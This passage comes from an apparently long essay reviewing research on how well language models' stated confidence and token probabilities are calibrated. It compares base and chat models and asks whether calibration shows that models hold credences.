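| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

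Tian and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that chat models state their confidence less well than base models do. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence within the same chat model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same measure across base and chat models. Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05 on both measures, and its chat version has 0.25 for token probabilities and 0.15 for stated confidence. The chat model's stated confidence is then better calibrated than its token probabilities, but both are worse calibrated than the base model's.

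The two studies still conflict, because in the newer one stated percentages are much worse calibrated than letter probabilities even within the chat models, with average ECEs of 0.61 and 0.22. Much of this gap probably arises because the newer study has models rate every option. A model that always says 90% and is right on 73% of questions would have an ECE of 0.17 if it rated only its own answers, as in the 2023 study. If it rated all four options, only 25% of which are right, its ECE would be 0.65.

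Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also applied a correction in producing the newer figures. They chose the percentage whose probability rose most relative to a prompt without the question, which may not be the percentage the model would have written.

Tian and colleagues' data also provide weak evidence of the ownership effect. GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia was 0.068 when it gave its answer and percentage together, and 0.131 when it gave the percentage in a later turn. On science questions, the figures were 0.234 and 0.340.

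*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared matched base and chat models using answer probabilities and stated confidence. Confidence increased after instruction tuning, but the direction of the change in calibration varied.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

Stated confidence can be too high on average and still discriminate well between right and wrong answers, but in small chat models it hardly varies. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for numerical confidence, and this modest discrimination came from the 3–13% of responses below the top of the scale. Yet confidence averaged across models was clearly related to how hard a question was, so the models have some information that their individual statements mostly don't express.

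The confidence a model expresses also depends on how it is asked to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to pick a number.

Larger models state less uniform confidence, but they aren't reliably better calibrated. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence followed its accuracy fairly well on one task, with a rank correlation of 0.55. It gave a confidence of 10 for its guess at the number of New York subway stations. On another task, it gave 100 for eleven of twelve facts and 95 for the twelfth, whether it was right or wrong.

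Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their authors' ages and genders. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a confidence of 67%, so a recent chat model can also be underconfident. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness. The study repeated the same three texts over a thousand sessions, so it can't show how common these results are.

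When a model estimates its accuracy before answering any questions, its answers can't influence the estimate. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o hard factual questions in batches of ten. When it had to answer them and estimate how many it got right, its estimate was 78% and its accuracy was 36%. When it only had to estimate how many it could answer, its estimate was 25%. On an easier set, the two estimates were 78% and 75%, and the accuracy was 74%. Answering seems to raise confidence mainly where the answers are poor, although each set had only 100 questions.

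But an answer also gives the model something to assess. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence beforehand was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would get right (AUROC 0.50), but its confidence afterwards reached 0.79. Gains on factual questions were modest. This makes sense if a model has to attempt a maths problem to discover how hard it is, while it either remembers a fact or doesn't.

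Training can improve a model's stated confidence without giving it a better estimate of its own accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. Their confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it tracked how concentrated their answers were. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) treats matching stated confidence to accuracy and matching it to internal confidence as separate goals, since a model can achieve the first without the second.

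### Experts, laypeople and cautious assistants

Another way to change the speaker is to tell the model to play a different character. If the assistant's manner caused the overconfidence, the model should be better calibrated when it plays a cautious character.

In an early test, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) began prompts with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The two prompts produced nearly the same distributions of stated confidence, accuracy, ECE and AUROC. Changing an adjective may not be enough to change the speaker, because both prompts still describe the assistant.

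Xu and colleagues found larger effects. They had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models were about equally accurate in every role, but they were more confident as the expert and less confident as the layperson. The researchers interpreted this as a bias in the models' confidence.

Their prompts don't support that reading. To measure accuracy, they told the model it was a layperson. To measure confidence, they described a layperson called A and asked how many questions A could answer. A low number is the right response, because real laypeople do badly on college physics. If the model is making a mistake, it is answering far too well when it plays a layperson.

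*HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes the same problem in models that play students, and calls it competence leakage. The simulated student's accuracy depends on the model and the prompt rather than on the learner it represents. Expert roles don't reliably raise accuracy either. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites earlier research which found that persona labels have small, hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice accuracy, and that expert personas can make models worse at recalling facts.

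Xu and colleagues' second set of roles gives cleaner evidence. They told the model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age, and asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet became underconfident in every role, while their accuracy hardly changed. Their stated confidence also followed stereotypes. For example, it was lower when they were given the role of a woman than that of a man. GPT-4o's confidence barely depended on the role. So a role can change some models' stated confidence without changing their ability, but the new figure is a guess about a type of person and is no better calibrated.

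All of these experiments measured stated confidence. To test whether the persona affects overconfidence in the probabilities of answer letters, researchers would have to record those probabilities under each role. If a chat model still gave its top letter a probability of 0.97 while playing a hesitant layperson, the persona would be a poor explanation for that number.

### What belongs to the role and what to the weights

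The speaker effects are good evidence that a chat model's stated confidence depends partly on the role it is playing. The assistant's confident tone plausibly comes from training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that nine chat models expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers unless asked to. When asked, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong. In the preference data used for post-training, people favoured text that expressed no uncertainty. A model trained on such preferences would learn to play a character who rarely hedges.

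This fits both the hidden-credence reading and the mixture reading. If the assistant is a character who usually knows the answer, text in the assistant's turn is more likely to be right than text from an unknown source. A model that had learned this would show the ownership effect without overstating any belief of its own.

Ownership can't explain overconfidence that appears before the model has given an answer. In the standard multiple-choice test, the model puts a probability of 0.97 on a letter before it has said anything. Gemma's initial answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment were also overconfident, and calibrating them required a temperature of 3.3. The prompt in that experiment had already cast the model as an assistant, but the chat models in the MMLU comparison were overconfident even on plain text with no assistant role. Either the weights produce the overconfidence regardless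 of who is speaking, or chat training has made the assistant the default speaker of almost any text.

Studies of models' internals also trace part of their stated overconfidence to the weights. *Wired for Overconfidence* found that the components that produce high stated confidence are insensitive to whether the answer is correct, and that adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for confidence from base models and used it to raise or lower the stated confidence of their chat versions in three model families. The direction therefore survives chat training, and the paper suggests that chat models' stated confidence may not reflect it faithfully. Changing the speaker could affect confidence by shifting the hidden states along this direction, but nobody has yet measured whether this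 happens when an answer moves from the assistant's turn to the user's.

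## Whether good calibration is a sign of credence at all

Calibration shows only that a set of numbers matches a set of facts, and the numbers needn't be degrees of belief. Suppose a base model gives answer B a probability of 0.7, its chat version gives it 0.97, and answers like this are right 70% of the time. On any of the three readings, this match isn't enough to show that 0.7 is the real belief and 0.97 a distortion of it.

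### Calibration without belief, and belief without calibration

If someone shuffles the answer key to a four-option exam so that each letter is correct on a random quarter of the questions, a program that prints 25% for every letter is perfectly calibrated on that exam without reading the questions.

People have credences if anything does, and they are often overconfident. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current models are also overconfident on average. Nobody infers from human overconfidence that people have no degrees of belief. As Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs.

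### The choice of questions

Calibration is a property of an agent's credences over a set of questions, and the same agent can be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another. A credence of 0.7 in a single proposition can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the proposition is just true or false.

An agent that gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and gets 800 of them right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. On a test made up of the 200 it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. One can build such a test for any agent that is more than 50% confident in something false. Selecting questions can also make an agent look better calibrated. If a chat model is 97% confident in every answer and right on 730 of 1,000, removing all but 23 of its 270 mistakes leaves it right on 730 of 753, or 97%. Only an agent that gives every truth a credence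 of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0 is calibrated on every possible set of questions.

Nobody put MMLU together in this way, and the base and chat models answered the same questions, so selection can't explain the difference in their calibration. OpenAI's chart shows that GPT-4 became worse calibrated after post-training on one subset of MMLU, but the effect of post-training may differ on other questions.

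Measured calibration depends on the test's difficulty, even when nobody chose the test to skew the result. Michael and colleagues found the most overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. An agent that is about equally confident in everything can show this pattern without any change in its beliefs.

### Credence as the chance of a yes

Hofweber and colleagues offer a direct way to turn token probabilities into credences. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure", "I couldn't agree more"), do the same for every way of dissenting, and calculate

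credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If assent gets 0.60, dissent gets 0.15 and evasive replies get the other 0.25, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every model has beliefs for it to measure. They argue that beliefs differ from other representations because a false belief is defective. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. The purpose of a base model's internal states is to help predict text, and a false picture of the world that predicts text well isn't defective for that purpose. On their view, base models therefore generally have no beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the purpose of these states, which can then become beliefs.

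On this account, only the chat model's number can be a credence, even if it is very overconfident and the base model's number is well calibrated.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) raise a problem for this argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, where they answer the cruder claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can't really know anything. They reply that humans track the truth in at least some domains, even though they are partly products of a process that maximises reproductive fitness. Hofweber and colleagues could say that tracking the truth isn't the same as having truth as a standard. But if human beliefs acquired that standard from a process that selected only for fitness, it's hard to see why text prediction couldn't produce it too. Levinstein and Herrmann's companion paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), treats whether these models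 have beliefs as an empirical question.

The formula also assumes that a stronger belief goes with a higher probability of "yes". On the objective reading, rewarding a model for its choice of answer pushes that probability towards 1 whether the model's estimate is 0.6 or 0.9. So the training that is supposed to turn the model's states into beliefs may stop the formula from measuring how strong those beliefs are.

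### Doubts about both numbers

Keeling and Street reject essentially the same formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which are neither a yes nor a no but do express an attitude to the proposition. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them, because the confidence a word expresses and the probability that the model says it are on different scales. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies on purpose, treating "I am quite sure that p" as an assent plus a comment on the model's own state. Lettered options don't solve this, since they give the model no way to answer "probably B".

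Another difficulty is that a model's probabilities depend on the temperature, which the user chooses, whereas its credences, if it has any, should be determined by its weights. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, which is normally 1. At that temperature, the probability for the chat model at the start of this section is 0.97. A researcher can lower it to 0.7 by raising the temperature until the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, but then the good calibration comes from the fitting and is no evidence that the model's credence was 0.7.

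Keeling and Street also distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a calibrated number. A model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person, and text prediction rewards imitation. They therefore wouldn't count either the base model's 0.7 or the chat model's 0.97 as a credence on current evidence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states more directly that a next-token probability of 0.7 is an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief.

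Keeling and Street are more sceptical of the measurements than of the models. They find it plausible that language models have credences, and *Deflating Deflationism*, their later paper with other co-authors (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025), is critical of arguments meant to debunk AI mentality in general.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs inside the network, because a model's behaviour is a limited guide. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

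- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Credences should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and rewording a claim doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

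Calibration comes up only in a footnote, not on the list. The footnote suggests also testing claims that a model couldn't know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

Both 0.7 and 0.97 are outputs, so by these standards they are at most evidence of a representation earlier in the model's computation, and not themselves beliefs. The base models have some advantage on the accuracy standard, because the Brier score is strictly proper and the six base models tested on MMLU had better Brier scores on average than their chat versions. They could still fall short on the other three standards.

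Researchers can easily find a representation that meets only one standard. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes were tracking something that merely coincided with truth on the original sentences. A probe that recovers a calibrated confidence from a chat model could fail in the same way.

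### The best case for calibration

Calibration is much better evidence when combined with discrimination. The program that prints 25% for every letter has no discrimination. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 and on 60% of those it gives 0.6, it must have some information about which answers are true. If its numbers also stay the same when the format changes, the information probably isn't just about the wording of one kind of test.

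I would take this as good evidence that base models carry information about the truth in a usable form.

Good calibration is weak evidence of belief. An insurer's mortality table is calibrated and separates high risks from low ones, but it doesn't believe anything. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about animal tracks in snow, which carry information about local wildlife although the snow knows nothing.

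The evidence that base models are stable across formats is also mixed. They were well calibrated on lettered, true/false and open questions, but not when one of the options was "none of the above". Good calibration in two formats also doesn't mean that a model gives an answer the same probability in both. It could give an answer a probability of 0.9 in one format and 0.6 in the other and still be calibrated in both, as long as, within each format, answers given 0.9 are right 90% of the time, answers given 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on.

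Li, He and Li (2026) tested this kind of agreement in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* They used 160 items with three possible labels each, exactly one of them correct, and asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off, the sum differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. It was no more coherent where it was more confident. Its stated probabilities had a smaller average error of 0.12.

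Switching off the reasoning may have made the model look worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues in which language models often violated the axioms of rational choice but followed them much better when they used more reasoning tokens.

Li, He and Li's measure is close to Hofweber and colleagues' formula, so that formula would also give this model a credence below one half in both a claim and its negation. For Hofweber and colleagues, that counts against a chat model's rationality but doesn't prove it irrational, because the model also learned from text that contradicts itself. For Herrmann and Levinstein, it is a reason to doubt that the number measures a belief at all. Acting on such numbers also loses money. Someone who sells two tickets for 40 cents each, one paying $1 if a claim is true and the other paying $1 if it is false, takes in 80 cents and has to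 pay out $1 either way. Li, He and Li didn't test a base model, but Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't expect one to be coherent, because its only task is to predict inconsistent text.

Calibration also doesn't measure how firmly a belief is held. A person can be 70% confident that a coin with a known bias will land heads, and 70% confident in a half-remembered date. Looking up the date can overturn the second belief, while one more toss barely affects the first. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a belief's probability predicts a meaningful part, but far from all, of the variation in how well it survives new information. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instead assesses firmness by checking whether a model is also consistently right about neighbouring facts.

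### Hedging, abstaining and betting

A credence should also guide action, for example by leading an unsure speaker to hedge, or to decline to answer when mistakes are costly.

Models can have good confidence estimates and still fail to act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often useful or calibrated, but that they kept answering when the penalties for mistakes were high. They would have scored much better if they had acted on that confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models bet against their own stated beliefs, even on tasks where they were well calibrated.

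Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate context, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability is the model's real credence, its decisions should shift systematically as that probability rises, and they should contain no further information about who is ill. If a model gives patients in two groups the same 30% probability but orders tests mainly for the group that turns out to be ill, its decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. The models' decisions did contain such information, but the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

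Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's many different responses to a case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions, some of them bets at various odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from some responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

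In the best models, asking once for a percentage gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses. This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for probabilities explicitly. It also suggests that the best candidate for a chat model's credence may be the percentage it states, rather than the base model's 0.7 or the 0.97 the chat model puts on a letter.

Smolin and Wilder inferred these beliefs from the models' responses without using the correct answers, so the beliefs could be badly calibrated and still predict behaviour well. If a chat model consistently overestimated risks and acted accordingly, we would have good reason to say that it has overconfident credences.

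How strong that claim is depends on what a credence is. If credences are just a compact description of consistent choices, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence for them. Keeling and Street think researchers usually mean an internal state that causes the choices. Predictable behaviour doesn't establish such a state, because the same facts about the patient could produce each response separately, without a shared internal state.

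It is also unclear whether the credence would belong to the model's weights or to a particular conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, the reasoning a model happened to write explained about half of the variation in the probabilities it then gave. Part of the credence may therefore form during the conversation. This complicates the hidden-credence reading, on which the estimate was in the weights all along.

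On present evidence, the strongest chat models meet the demand for action better than base models, but mostly because researchers have tested chat models. A base model asked to continue a story about a bet predicts what the character would do, which needn't be what the model's own estimate would recommend. (Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use is easier for it to meet, since a representation can qualify by helping to determine the next-token probabilities.)

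A betting test on base models could still be informative. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.7 because it blends 70 authors who are sure of B with 30 who are sure of something else. Characters in its stories should buy a ticket that pays $1 if B is correct about 70% of the time, whether the ticket costs 10 cents or 90. If the 0.7 is one uncertain speaker's estimate, nearly all of them should buy the ticket when it costs less than 70 cents, and hardly any when it costs more. Smolin and Wilder found that strong chat models come close to this second pattern, with decisions that switch at a threshold.
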